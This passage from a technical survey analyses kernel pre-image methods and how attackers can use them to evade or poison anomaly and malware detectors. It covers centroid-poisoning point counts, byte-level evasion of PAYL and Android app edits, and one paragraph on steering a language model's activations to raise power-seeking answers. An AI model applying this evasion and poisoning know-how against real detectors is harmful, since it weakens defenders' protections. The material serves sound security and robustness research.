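The iteration is a form of gradient ascent. Rearranging the formula shows that each step moves x by σ²∇Ψ(x)/Ψ(x), which is uphill if Ψ(x) is positive. If all the weights are positive, as they are for a centroid, a step never makes the guess worse. *Theoretical insights on the pre-image resolution in machine learning* (2024) proves that the iteration is a majorize-minimization algorithm, which means that each step minimises a simpler function lying above the objective, in this case a quadratic. The quadratic touches the objective at the current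 guess, so lowering it also lowers the objective. The paper also links the iteration to mean shift, a standard method for finding the peaks of a density estimate.

The peak the iteration finds depends on where it starts. For the mean of φ(0) and φ(4), starting from 1.9 gives 1.605, 0.684, 0.021 and 0.001, while starting from 2.1 leads to 3.999. If it starts from exactly 2, it stays there, although 2 is a poor solution. The two peaks are equally good here only because the weights are equal. With weights of 0.7 on φ(0) and 0.3 on φ(4), the best input is near 0, at a distance of 0.424 from Ψ, but a search that starts from 3.5 ends near 4, at a distance of 0.990.

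The formula can fail more badly when the weights have different signs. Let Ψ = φ(0) − φ(1), again with σ = 1. The denominator is then zero at x = 0.5, so a guess of 0.49 leads to −99.5 and a guess of 0.51 leads to 100.5. At either of these points, both kernel values are so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to zero, and the next step divides zero by zero.

The iteration can also converge to the wrong answer. At 0.6, Ψ is negative, so the step goes downhill. The next guess is 10.5, and the sequence eventually settles at 1.544, the input furthest from Ψ, at a distance of 1.704. The nearest input is −0.544, at a distance of 0.818. An attacker imitating a centroid avoids these failures because the centroid's weights are all positive, but a point taken from a support vector machine or kernel PCA usually has weights of both signs.

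One can derive a similar iteration for polynomial kernels, but when Kwok and Tsang tried it on handwritten digits, it did not converge even after repeated restarts.

### Locating the input from distances

Kwok and Tsang's method locates the input without iteration, using its distances to several training inputs. These distances are calculated from the feature-space point. Kwok and Tsang compare the method to satellite navigation, which calculates an unknown location from its distances to known ones.

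For a Gaussian kernel, the method computes the distance Dᵢ from Ψ to φ(xᵢ) for each training input and keeps the nearest few. It then converts each Dᵢ to an input-space distance dᵢ with the logarithmic formula from the previous section, as if Ψ were the image of a real input.

The unknown x should then satisfy ‖x − xᵢ‖² = dᵢ² for every neighbour xᵢ. Subtracting the average of these equations from each one removes the ‖x‖² term they share and leaves linear equations in x. Usually no x satisfies them all, so the method solves them by least squares.

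The mean of φ(0) and φ(1) is at a distance of 0.444 from each, which converts to an input-space distance of 0.455. The test for an exact pre-image in the previous section gave 0.662 because it converted the inner product instead. The two conversions agree only if Ψ has length 1. No number x is 0.455 from both 0 and 1, but subtracting x² = 0.455² from (x − 1)² = 0.455² gives 1 − 2x = 0, so the method returns the right answer, 0.5.

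The same procedure goes wrong for the mean of φ(0) and φ(4). The converted distances are 0.758 from each, but no input can be that close to both 0 and 4. Subtracting the equations hides this inconsistency and gives 16 − 8x = 0, so the method returns 2, which is much further from Ψ than either original input. Using only near neighbours helps only if they all belong to one cluster. Kwok and Tsang warn that pre-images of cluster centroids may fall outside the data distribution.

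The method also requires a kernel from which one can recover the distances between inputs. The Gaussian kernel and polynomial kernels of odd degree qualify, but polynomial kernels of even degree do not. The method can return only combinations of the chosen neighbours. The experiments used ten neighbours, so the answer lies in a space of at most nine dimensions, even if the inputs are pictures with 256 pixels.

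Kwok and Tsang tested it on the USPS collection of handwritten digits, stored as 16-by-16-pixel pictures. They trained kernel PCA on each digit separately with either 300 or 60 examples, added noise to 100 test pictures and tried to recover the originals. With a Gaussian kernel, their method's pictures were closer to the originals than those from the fixed-point iteration. For both methods, they chose the number of kernel PCA directions using the clean test pictures, which a real user would not have.

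N'konzi and Klus cite 2008 work by Teixeira and colleagues, who got better results by starting the fixed-point iteration from the distance method's answer than by using either method alone.

### Learning the way back

Bakır and colleagues treated the problem as one of prediction. Every training input xᵢ is an exact pre-image of φ(xᵢ), so anyone with the training data already has n solved examples. The method describes each φ(xᵢ) by its coordinates zᵢ along the leading directions of kernel PCA. It then fits a function Γ from coordinates to inputs, with one output for each pixel or other component. The usual choice of fit is kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on complexity. The result has the form

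Γ(z) = Σᵢ l(z, zᵢ)bᵢ,

where l is a second kernel, applied to the coordinates, and the bᵢ are lists of numbers that the regression determines. To find an input for a new point Ψ, one computes its coordinates z and evaluates Γ(z).

This method needs one round of training instead of a separate search for each point. Bakır and colleagues add that it can compute pre-images in discrete input spaces, which earlier methods could not. The Python library scikit-learn uses it for its inverse transform, according to the library's *Kernel PCA* example page.

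However, Γ is fitted only to points that have exact pre-images. The method assumes that Ψ lies near these points, and the fit does not directly minimize the distance between Ψ and φ(Γ(z)). If l is Gaussian, every term of Γ(z) shrinks to zero as z moves away from the training coordinates, so for a very unusual point the method returns values close to zero, whatever the best input is.

The learned map can also fail on ordinary points. N'konzi and Klus trained it on 750 points from two nested circles, with radii of 1 and 0.3, using a Gaussian kernel with a width of about 0.22. For test points from the same circles, it sometimes returned a point on the wrong circle. Tuning the penalty alone did not fix this.

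### Two methods that end in a weighted average

In *A closed-form solution for the pre-image problem in kernel-based machines*, Honeine and Richard look for a formula that needs neither iteration nor a second kernel. They construct a coordinate system for feature space in which the inner products of the training points match those of the original inputs as closely as possible. Matching inner products also matches lengths and angles, so the map between the two sets of points is close to an isometry. The method then picks the input whose inner products with the training inputs agree with the coordinates of Ψ.

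Let X be the matrix with the training inputs as its columns, K the table of kernel values, α the list of weights and η the strength of a penalty that keeps the coordinates simple. The answer is

x = (XXᵀ)⁻¹X(XᵀX − ηK⁻¹)α.

If η is zero, the inverse cancels and this becomes x = Xα = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ. The method then takes the weighted sum that defines Ψ and replaces each φ(xᵢ) with xᵢ, so the kernel affects the answer only through the weights. Honeine and Richard used η = 10⁻⁹ in their reported tests.

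N'konzi and Klus arrived at the same weighted sum from the reproducing property. For a point with kernel PCA coordinates z, their reconstruction map is

x = x̄ + X̃Az,

where x̄ is the average training input, X̃ contains the training inputs minus that average, and A contains the weights that define the kernel PCA directions. These are all by-products of running kernel PCA, so the map needs no further training. N'konzi and Klus prove that among all maps of the form x̄ + Wz, this one reproduces the training inputs with the smallest squared error. With a linear kernel it is the reconstruction of ordinary principal component analysis. Both results hold whether or not the feature space contains the coordinate functions that their uniqueness proof relies on. For noisy data they add an optional penalty δ, which shrinks the less important directions.

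The map is limited because it is linear. The centroid has coordinates z = 0 under every kernel, so the map always returns the average input for it. For the training inputs 0 and 4 with σ = 1, that is again 2, the worst approximation to the centroid of any input between them. Kwok and Tsang used such averages as the baseline when they made pictures of their cluster centres, and found their own pictures more appealing.

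### The comparison on handwritten digits

Early tests of these methods were small. Honeine and Richard trained kernel PCA on 1,000 noisy digits of 28 by 28 pixels and restored ten others. The fixed-point iteration took up to an hour of computing time for 10,000 iterations and gave poor pictures. The distance method took five minutes. Their own method took 1.5 seconds and gave the best pictures, judged by eye.

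N'konzi and Klus ran a larger comparison on the USPS digits, with 2,000 pictures for training, 1,000 for testing and 100 for tuning. They kept 50 or 100 kernel PCA directions and tried five kernels at four noise levels, adding noise to both the training and test pictures. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel against the clean picture with 50 directions:

| Kernel | Noise level | Learned map (Bakır and colleagues) | Isometry method (Honeine and Richard) | Linear map (N'konzi and Klus) |
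|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.0031 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |
| Gaussian | 0.1 | 0.0062 | 0.0075 | 0.0074 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.041 |
| Linear | 0 | 0.35 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.30 | 130,000 | 0.0062 |

The cosine kernel is the normalised linear kernel of the previous section. On clean pictures with a Gaussian kernel, the older learned map had the lowest error, up to 43.6% below that of the other two. At a noise level of 0.1, its error was still 16.2% lower with 50 directions, but at higher noise levels it only matched the linear map.

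The learned map probably fails with the linear kernel because kernel ridge regression has no constant term, so with that kernel it cannot add back the average picture. The other two methods score identically on clean data, which fits the algebra above, since both reduce to the same weighted sum when their penalties go to zero. Their difference under heavy noise is harder to interpret, because N'konzi and Klus describe tuning the penalty for their own map and for the learned map, but not for the isometry method.

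With 2,000 training and 2,000 test pictures, the linear map also ran 160 times faster than the learned map and 94 times faster than the isometry method.

These results depend heavily on the kernel width, which was 40. The reported scores imply pixel values between −1 and 1, so any two clean pictures are at most 32 apart, which is less than one width. Over such short distances a Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear one, which explains why the linear map did about equally well with both. Pre-images are also easiest to find at these distances, because the gap to the nearest input is small.

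N'konzi and Klus tried narrower kernels on two larger image datasets, approximating the Gaussian feature map with 2,000 random features. On 28-by-28 digits, narrowing the kernel from a width of 40 to 5 raised the linear map's error from 0.0062 to 0.014. The learned map's error rose from 0.0047 to 0.12, so it was more accurate than the linear map at a width of 40 but far less accurate at 5.

*Comparative Analysis in Pre-image Algorithms of Kernel PCA* (Czaja and Ji, 2026) compares older algorithms with neural networks trained for the task. One of the networks gave the best reconstructions. Czaja and Ji call these networks adversarial because two networks are trained against each other, not because they have anything to do with attacks.

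### Does the error bound cover the Gaussian kernel?

N'konzi and Klus give a guarantee that they believe no other method has. If y is the best approximate pre-image, x is the output of their map and ε is the distance from Ψ to φ(y), then

‖y − x‖ ≤ ε‖π‖,

where ‖π‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the coordinate functions in feature space. A small gap would thus ensure that the linear map's answer is close to the best one.

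The bound holds for the kernel (xy + 1)² on single numbers, where the linear map π has norm 1/√2. The input whose image under φ is closest to the mean of φ(0) and φ(1) is 0.590, at a distance of 0.198. The linear map returns 0.5, which differs from 0.590 by 0.090, within the limit of 0.198/√2 = 0.140.

N'konzi and Klus describe the bound as independent of the kernel's structure, but ‖π‖ is infinite for the Gaussian kernel, so the bound gives no information there. The mean of φ(0) and φ(s) shows this when inputs can be any number. As s grows, the best input stays very close to 0 or s and the gap never exceeds 0.708, while the linear map returns s/2. The difference between the two answers grows without limit, so no finite ‖π‖ could satisfy the inequality.

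Restricting the inputs to a bounded interval does not help. With σ = 1, expanding the kernel as a power series gives

k(x, y) = Σₙ eₙ(x)eₙ(y), where eₙ(x) = xⁿe^(−x²/2)/√(n!).

The functions eₙ are perpendicular in feature space and have length 1, so the squared length of Σₙ aₙeₙ is Σₙ aₙ². To write the coordinate function x in this form, we multiply and divide it by e^(x²/2) and expand e^(x²/2) as a power series. The squares of the nonzero coefficients are 1, 1.5, 1.875, 2.1875 and so on. They keep increasing, so their sum is infinite. This agrees with Karvonen's theorem that the Gaussian feature space contains no coordinate function.

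We can still use the map's formula under a Gaussian kernel, because we can always compute Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ. N'konzi and Klus's approximation argument for this case is enough to define the output, but not to give a finite bound. They also guarantee that the map finds an exact pre-image whenever one exists, but this is of little use here because a weighted sum over two or more distinct inputs never has an exact pre-image.

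Replacing x with a function of finite length that stays close to it, such as xe^(−x²/2σ²), which has length σ, gives a weaker bound. The replacement adds an error term that depends on the size of the weights and on how far the inputs are from the origin relative to σ, so the linear map is easiest to justify when the kernel is wide.

### What these scores mean for an attacker

All these comparisons measure how closely the output resembles a clean original. That is the right test for restoring pictures, but an attacker needs an input whose feature-space point is close to Ψ, or one that changes the detector's decision.

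The two aims can lead to opposite answers. Suppose that the original was either 0 or 4, with equal probability, and that Ψ is the mean of φ(0) and φ(4). Guessing 2 gives a squared error of 4 in both cases. Guessing 0 gives a squared error of either 0 or 16, which averages 8, so 2 is better by the usual score. But a centroid detector with its centre at Ψ and a radius of 1 accepts 0 and 4, which are 0.707 from the centre, and flags 2, which is 1.109 away.

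An attacker who knows the kernel and the weights can run several methods, use the objective at the start of this section to measure how close each candidate is, and start the fixed-point iteration from the best one. A method that often fails can still be useful if it sometimes gives a good starting point. If only the decision matters, the attacker can skip Ψ and search for an input that changes the detector's score.

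Some current work outside security does judge pre-images by their effect. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the behaviour of language models by editing their activations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The method describes each activation by 20 kernel PCA coordinates under a polynomial kernel and shifts them towards the average for a desired behaviour. It then turns the result back into an activation using kernel ridge regression, as in the learned map. It also adds back whatever is lost when the original activation is converted to coordinates and back, so that a shift of zero leaves the activation unchanged.

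On a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the kernel method raised the probability of choosing power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for adding a fixed vector to the activation. It did worse on humorous writing, raising a 100-point score by 28.2, compared with 54.9 for the fixed vector. Raval and colleagues could write any list of numbers into the model, so every output of the regression was usable. Someone who can only type prompts would still have to find a text that produces the edited activation.

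## Strings, programs and other inputs that must be valid

Most of the methods in the previous section treat an input as a list of numbers that can take any value. The fixed-point iteration, for example, returns a weighted average of training inputs. Network requests and programs cannot be averaged this way. A request is a sequence of bytes, and no byte lies halfway between "a" and "b" in any useful sense. A server must also accept the resulting request, and a resulting program must run and still do its job.

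A method can choose from existing objects instead of constructing a new one. *Deep Sketched Output Kernel Regression for Structured Prediction* (2024) compares the target point with every member of a list of candidates and returns the closest. This suits tasks such as identifying a molecule, where the possible answers are known in advance, but it can't find an answer that isn't on the list. For strings, a better understanding of the feature space allows a more direct approach.

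### The spectrum kernel

Leslie, Eskin and Noble (2002), in *The Spectrum Kernel*, introduced a kernel for classifying proteins, which they treated as strings of amino acids. For a chosen k, φ(x) has one coordinate for each possible string u of k letters, called a k-gram. The coordinate is |x|ᵤ, the number of times u occurs in x, and the kernel is

⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ = Σᵤ |x|ᵤ|y|ᵤ.

With k = 2, the string "aabab" contains aa once, ab twice and ba once, while "abba" contains ab, bb and ba once each. They share ab and ba, so the kernel value is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3.

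For bytes and k = 3, φ(x) has 256³ (about 16.8 million) coordinates, but at most 998 are nonzero for a 1,000-byte request. We can therefore write φ(x) as a short list, which is impossible with a Gaussian kernel. Kloft and Laskov used 3-grams in their web-traffic experiments and divided each φ(x) by its length so that a request's score did not depend on its size.

Even the smallest possible edit moves a string's point in this space by a discrete step. Changing one byte in the middle of a string replaces three 3-grams. If all the 3-grams involved are different, this moves the normalised point of a 1,000-byte request by about 0.08 and that of a ten-byte string by 0.87, so long inputs allow much finer adjustments than short ones.

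### Strings as paths through a graph

Suppose we want a string whose 2-grams are exactly ab and cd, once each. A string with two 2-grams has three letters, and the middle letter belongs to both. It would have to be both b and c, so no such string exists. The nearest realisable points are at distance 1, and four strings reach them: "ab", "cd", "abcd" and "cdab". The first two lack one of the required 2-grams, and the other two contain an extra one.

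Other counts match several strings. Both "aabab" and "abaab" contain aa once, ab twice and ba once, so they share a feature-space point.

Cortes, Mohri and Weston (2005), in *A General Regression Technique for Learning Transductions*, used a graph to find strings that exactly match predicted k-gram counts. Each (k−1)-gram is a vertex, and each required k-gram is an arrow from its first k−1 letters to its last k−1. For k = 2, the vertices are single letters, and ab is an arrow from a to b. A count of two means two copies of the arrow. A string with the required counts is a path that uses every arrow exactly once, called an Euler path.

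Such a path exists exactly when two conditions hold. First, each vertex must have as many arrows coming in as going out, except that the path may start at a vertex with one extra arrow out and end at one with one extra arrow in. The counts {ab: 1, cd: 1} fail because both a and c have an extra arrow out, and a path can't start in two places. Second, the arrows must all be connected. The counts {ab: 1, ba: 1, cd: 1, dc: 1} balance at every letter, but no path can get from the first pair of arrows to the second. The theorem in Cortes and colleagues' paper includes only the balance condition, though they deal with disconnected graphs later.

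Checking both conditions takes little time, and their algorithm finds a path in time proportional to the length of the string. For the counts shared by "aabab" and "abaab", the path must start at a and end at b. It can follow the arrow from a to itself either at the beginning, which gives "aabab", or after returning to a, which gives "abaab".

The number of matching strings can grow very quickly. In "abacada", the stretches between successive a's can come in any order without changing the 2-gram counts, so all six orderings share the same point. With 20 different stretches there would be 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The same happens for k = 3 whenever a two-character piece repeats. The fragments ", read, delete, " and ", delete, read, " have the same 3-grams because the comma and space occur three times in each. A detector that uses only 3-gram counts gives both the same score, even if the order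 changes what the receiving program does. Increasing k makes these coincidences rarer.

In *Deciding unique decodability of bigram counts via finite automata*, Kontorovich and Trachtenberg proved that a finite automaton can recognise the strings that are uniquely determined by their bigram counts. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string letter by letter and accepts or rejects it. If the automaton for this task must be deterministic, the number of states it needs grows exponentially with the size of the alphabet.

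### Getting close when no string matches

Learned counts are often fractions or fail the conditions for a path. Cortes and colleagues round them to whole numbers, run the same algorithm and join any separate pieces. This always gives a string, but not necessarily the nearest one. In one of their examples, the target is {ab: 1, bc: 1, ca: 1, cb: 1}, and the string must start and end with a. The algorithm returns "abcba", which lacks ca and has an unwanted ba, so its distance from the target is √2. The string "abca" lacks only cb, so its distance is 1.

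Weighted sums are easier to approximate than these small examples suggest. If we write one string after another, the new string contains all the k-grams of both and only k−1 more, at the join. So for long strings, φ(xy) is almost equal to φ(x) + φ(y). For example, if two 1,000-byte requests share no 3-grams and neither repeats any, the mean of their normalised points lies 0.707 from each of them but only about 0.29 from the normalised point of their concatenation. That point lies in almost the same direction as the mean, and most of the gap arises because every normalised point has length 1 while the mean is shorter.

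With the Gaussian kernel, by contrast, no input approximates the mean of two distant inputs better than one of the originals does. Kloft and Laskov used concatenation to approximate their ideal attack points, and noted that it makes the requests longer and therefore conspicuous. Concatenation also can't produce negative weights, because adding text at the end of a string never removes a k-gram.

### What Fogla and Lee proved

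Kloft and Laskov state that finding the sequence closest to a given k-gram vector is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. No such algorithm is known. They cite *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (Fogla and Lee, 2006), but the theorem in that paper is about a different problem.

Fogla and Lee studied attacks that encode a malicious payload so that its bytes resemble normal traffic. They modelled the detector as a finite automaton. The payload is fixed, and the attacker chooses only a table that replaces each of its byte values with one found in normal traffic, with no two values sharing a replacement. The attacker must send the table along with the encoded payload. Fogla and Lee proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any table makes the automaton accept the combined string. NP-complete problems are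 NP-hard problems whose solutions are easy to check. They state the same result for another simple encoding but don't give the proof.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task is to assign true or false to each variable so that a list of conditions all hold, where each condition requires at least one of three statements about the variables to be true. Fogla and Lee represent each variable by one byte value of the payload, with two possible replacements that stand for true and false. For each condition, the automaton has a section with seven routes, one for each combination of truth values that satisfies the condition. The encoded string gets through every section exactly when the table of replacements represents a solution.

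The proof as written uses 256 byte values, which limits it to 128 variables. Formal hardness concerns instances of unlimited size, so the theorem needs an alphabet that can also grow.

The difficulty in this construction comes from having to preserve a payload. A poisoner who only wants to move a centroid may have no payload, and the theorem does not cover that case. Without normalisation, part of the nearest-string problem is easy. If we ignore the requirement that the arrows form one connected piece, finding the closest balanced counts is a network-flow problem with convex costs, which can be solved efficiently. The connection requirement could still make the full problem hard.

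Normalisation can matter too. In *On the String Kernel Pre-Image Problem with Applications in Drug Discovery*, Giguère, Rolland and colleagues (2014) looked for the peptide, a short chain of amino acids, with the highest score Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x) under a string kernel. For a fixed length and an unnormalised kernel, an existing method finds the best string in polynomial time, but that string tends to be repetitive. If the kernel counts two-letter substrings, "AAAAA" has a feature vector of length 4, because it contains AA four times, while the vector of "ABCDE" has length only 2. Normalising the kernel removes this bias and makes the string with the highest score also the nearest one, as under a Gaussian kernel. However, Giguère and colleagues conjecture that it also makes the problem NP-hard.

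### Why worst-case hardness gives little protection

The instances of an NP-hard problem that occur in practice may be much easier than the ones used to prove it hard. An attacker also doesn't need the best solution if the detector tolerates some deviation from normal.

Fogla and Lee showed this by testing their methods on PAYL, a detector that compares the frequencies of short byte sequences in network traffic with those in normal traffic. When the detector used single bytes, a commercial optimiser took an average of 6.5 seconds and came within 0.2% of the best possible solution. When it used pairs of bytes, they ran a simple search that repeatedly changed one entry of the table and kept the best replacement, which took about ten minutes. Both methods produced attacks that scored below the alarm threshold, which Fogla and Lee had set to give false alarms on 1% of normal traffic. However,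 using pairs increased the size of the smallest successful attack from 1,460 to 2,190 bytes.

Fogla and Lee also argue that getting within a fixed margin of the best solution is NP-hard. This too concerns the worst case, and their experiment still produced near-optimal results.

Giguère and colleagues similarly found the best peptide of 15 amino acids under the normalised kernel, although the problem is conjectured to be hard. There are about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ such peptides, too many to check one by one. Their search groups the peptides by how they end and computes an upper limit on the score in each group. It discards a group when this limit is below the best score found so far. A later paper, *Algorithms for the Hard Pre-Image Problem of String Kernels* (Giguère, Rolland and colleagues, 2015), presents the approach as a way to find optimal solutions for many string kernels.

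### From strings to working programs

A string of bytes can have the right k-grams and still be useless as a program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe this difficulty in general terms in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Their "problem space" is the input space. As with kernels, some feature vectors usually correspond to no object and others to several. The inverse feature-mapping problem is to find an object whose features equal or approximate a chosen vector.

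This pre-image problem can arise without kernels. Most modern malware detectors use features that their designers list explicitly. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, records whether an app contains each of a large number of components, such as permissions and web addresses. Each coordinate is 1 or 0, and a linear support vector machine computes the score. The theorem that weighted sums of Gaussian points have no pre-image does not apply to such a detector. The more general argument still applies, because an attacker can choose a vector only indirectly, by choosing a program. Here the limits come mainly from the rules that software must follow, not from the curvature of a kernel's feature space.

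Pierazzi and colleagues describe four kinds of constraint on an attack. The attacker can make only certain edits, for example adding code but not removing it. The edited object must keep its original behaviour. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so researchers check this with tests. The object should also look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, the edits must survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

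Satisfying these constraints often changes features that the attacker did not intend to change. A new function call may need valid parameters and an imported library, and each can turn on other features. If x is the original vector and δ is the intended change, the edited program has the vector x + δ + η, where η contains the side effects. These side effects can move the score in either direction, and the same added code can have different side effects in different programs.

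Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a successful feature-space attack exists under the feature constraints. They also show that such a feature-space attack is sufficient if, for every permitted change δ, some valid edit produces exactly that change. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but programs generally don't.

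### How often attacks survive the constraints

A feature-space attack can easily produce a vector that no real input could have. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. One altered vector describes a page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other websites. The same vector has the value 0.5 for a feature that records whether the page uses a certain function, although only 0 and 1 are valid.

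Ben-Tov and colleagues' system learns rules of this kind from data and adjusts each attack to obey them. In earlier work, attacks that had to obey such rules succeeded at most 60.0% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the rules make classifiers more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with the same type of rules. These results are still in feature space, and rules learned from examples can miss a real constraint, so a vector that obeys them all may not correspond to a working page.

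Tests on actual programs avoid this uncertainty. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) allowed only edits that add working code to an Android app and leave its existing behaviour intact. Using only the detector's verdicts, their attack succeeded in 78.8% of cases on average across seven detectors and three sets of features. Side effects may also matter less than expected. *PAD* (2023) found that they did not notably weaken attacks in preliminary experiments on a refined version of DREBIN's features.

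Detectors that observe a running program present another difficulty, because a program can behave differently each time it runs. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) found in *Tarallo* that a change computed from one recorded run might not work on the next. When they accounted for several runs, up to 99% of the modified programs evaded detection when executed again. But only 89% kept their original behaviour, so counting evasions alone would overstate the number of working attacks.

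None of these studies measures what share of feature-space changes is realisable, and that share could be tiny. The two studies of real programs show that an attacker can still find a realisable point on the wrong side of the detector's boundary.

Defenders can use the same edits in training. When McFadden and colleagues retrained a detector on examples that had evaded it, the attack success rate fell below 17%, even for attackers with full access to the detector. The protection weakened when attackers could make edits that the defender had not used in training.

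### Feature maps that permitted edits cannot exploit

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) propose choosing features that the attacker's edits can move in only one direction. Many guarantees for classifiers cover only small changes to an input. That makes sense for pictures, which have to look the same to a person, but a malware author can add a lot of code as long as the program still works. Gimenez and colleagues therefore limit the kinds of edit but not their number.

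Let P be a program and P′ any program that the permitted edits can produce from it. The design has two requirements. No edit may lower any feature, so every coordinate of φ(P′) is at least as large as in φ(P). The classifier f must be monotone, meaning that raising a feature never lowers its score. Together they give

f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)),

so if the detector flags P, it also flags P′. The attacker may know everything about the detector and still cannot get a flagged program accepted through these edits.

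The number of imported functions is a suitable feature if the attacker can add imports but not remove them, because the attacker can then only increase it. The proportion of bytes with a certain value is unsuitable because adding other bytes lowers it. If 10 of a program's 100 bytes have that value, adding 100 others halves the proportion to 5%. The normalised spectrum kernel has the same weakness, because adding text reduces the share of every k-gram absent from the added text. A centroid detector with this kernel therefore cannot guarantee that adding content won't help an attacker evade detection, since enough normal-looking text moves an input closer to the mean.

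Monotone classifiers also can't use some useful evidence. In a linear monotone detector, every weight must be zero or positive, so a feature typical of harmless programs can never lower the score. Gimenez and colleagues note that earlier monotone detectors lost considerable accuracy. Their hand-picked set has only 40 features, compared with several thousand in EMBER, a standard set for Windows programs. The guarantee also depends on a correct list of the attacker's abilities. For example, someone with the source code may be able to remove imports, which would invalidate a feature that counts them.

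Gimenez and colleagues also argue that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one with different features. The simplest proof uses the detector's verdict as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. If the detector is robust, edits can change the verdict from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so this feature meets the requirement. Their own proof uses the score and assumes that edits never lower it, which is a stronger condition than their definition of robustness, since that concerns only the verdict. Neither proof helps to build a robust detector, because both take the new features from a detector that is already robust.

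ERDALT learns from examples of attacks which combinations of features a detector can safely use. For example, if an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent one, the count of the first call falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same, so the detector can safely use the sum. ERDALT can learn such combinations only for edits that appear in its training examples, so the guarantee does not apply to other kinds of edits.

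## Poisoning a centroid detector: the ideal attack and the attack that inputs allow

An attacker can evade a trained detector with one input on the side of the boundary it accepts as normal, but poisoning usually takes many inputs. For a centroid detector, we can calculate how far each input moves the centroid, and therefore how much smaller that shift is when the best point in feature space has no matching input.

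Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph published the first analysis of this attack in 2006. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) recalls that the analysis began with an email virus detector whose designers had not considered that an attacker might contaminate its training data. He describes the detector as a sphere of fixed radius, "possibly in a kernel-space", and assumes the attacker can place points anywhere on its surface.

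### The greedy-optimal point

Kloft and Laskov start from a detector with centre c and radius r, trained on n harmless inputs. The attacker wants it to accept a target input A, such as a request that exploits a flaw in a web server. At first φ(A) lies outside the sphere, at a distance R from the centre. Let a be the unit vector that points from the centre to the target:

a = (φ(A) − c)/R.

When the detector accepts a new point p, its centre moves to

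c′ = c + (p − c)/n.

The movement towards the target is (p − c)·a/n. Since the detector accepts only points within r of its centre, (p − c)·a is at most r, and it reaches r only when

p = c + ra.

The greedy-optimal attack point lies on the surface of the sphere, in the direction of the target. Adding it moves the centre along that same line, so the attack direction a does not change, and the next optimal point is again a distance r ahead of the centre. Each point moves the centre by r/n, so after i points the relative displacement is exactly i/n. The detector accepts the target once the relative displacement reaches (R − r)/r.

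A detector that keeps all its data is harder to move, because each new point has less weight than the last. The i-th attack point adds only 1/(n + i) to the displacement, and the sum of these terms is at most ln(1 + i/n). The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points for a displacement of D. With n = 1,000, the two kinds of detector compare as follows:

| Displacement, in radii | Points needed if the detector keeps all data | Points needed with a fixed window |
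|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 19,086 | 3,000 |

Kloft and Laskov conclude that a detector with a fixed window is not secure against an attacker who controls all the incoming data, because the attacker's effort grows only linearly with displacement (right column), rather than exponentially as it does when the detector keeps all the data (middle column). But this difference matters only for distant targets. The 20 web exploits in their experiments needed displacements between 0.058 and 0.179, and over that range keeping all the data increases the attacker's effort by at most about 10%. Keeping all the data also makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes in traffic.

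Nelson's version lets the detector retrain in batches, which helps the defender slightly. If the detector retrains only once, the attacker has to place every point on the original sphere and needs about 220 points for a displacement of 0.18. An attack spread over several rounds works best when the total training data grows by the same factor each round.

The fixed-window result applies to a detector that stores only its centre. If the detector stores points and discards a random one for each new one, the displacement is still i/n on average. Discarding the oldest point is slightly worse for the defender, because the first points discarded come from around the original centre and had been keeping the centroid near it. Under this rule, the attacker needs about 166 points to move the centroid by 0.18.

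Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack on a detector that discards the stored point nearest to the new one, using 100 training points in 2 to 100 dimensions. The attacker's progress was still linear, and in high dimensions it was even faster than against the detector that stores only its centre. This rule had seemed safer because a cluster of attack points would mostly replace one another. Under it, the attacker's best position is usually at the corner of a region in which one stored point is the nearest.

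### What a Gaussian kernel leaves the attacker

In all of these calculations, the attacker can choose p freely. But the ideal point has no pre-image under a Gaussian kernel or any other kernel with k(x, x) = 1, including the normalised 3-gram kernel. These kernels map every input to the surface of the unit sphere, and the ideal point lies inside the sphere because it is a weighted average of φ(A) and the training points.

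To find the attacker's best input, we can write both the detector's test and the attacker's progress as kernel values. Let c(x) be the average of k(x, xᵢ) over the training inputs. The detector accepts x if

c(x) ≥ τ, where τ = (1 + ‖c‖² − r²)/2.

As a share of the ideal step, the progress from submitting x is

(k(x, A) − c(x) + ‖c‖² − c(A)) / (rR).

Only the first two terms depend on x, so the attacker should maximise k(x, A) − c(x) among the inputs the detector accepts. A good input resembles the target and differs from the normal data as much as the detector allows.

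Suppose that σ = 1, the training inputs are 0 and 1, the target is 4, and the detector accepts x if c(x) ≥ 0.5. Then ‖c‖² = 0.803, r = 0.896 and R = 1.339. The detector accepts everything from about −0.72 to 1.72. Within this range, 1.72 is the closest input to the target and also has the lowest possible c(x), so it is the best choice. The progress is

(0.074 − 0.5 + 0.803 − 0.006) / (0.896 × 1.339) ≈ 0.31,

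or 31% of the ideal step. The point φ(1.72) is as far from the centre as the detector permits, but its direction is 72 degrees away from the direction of the target, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31.

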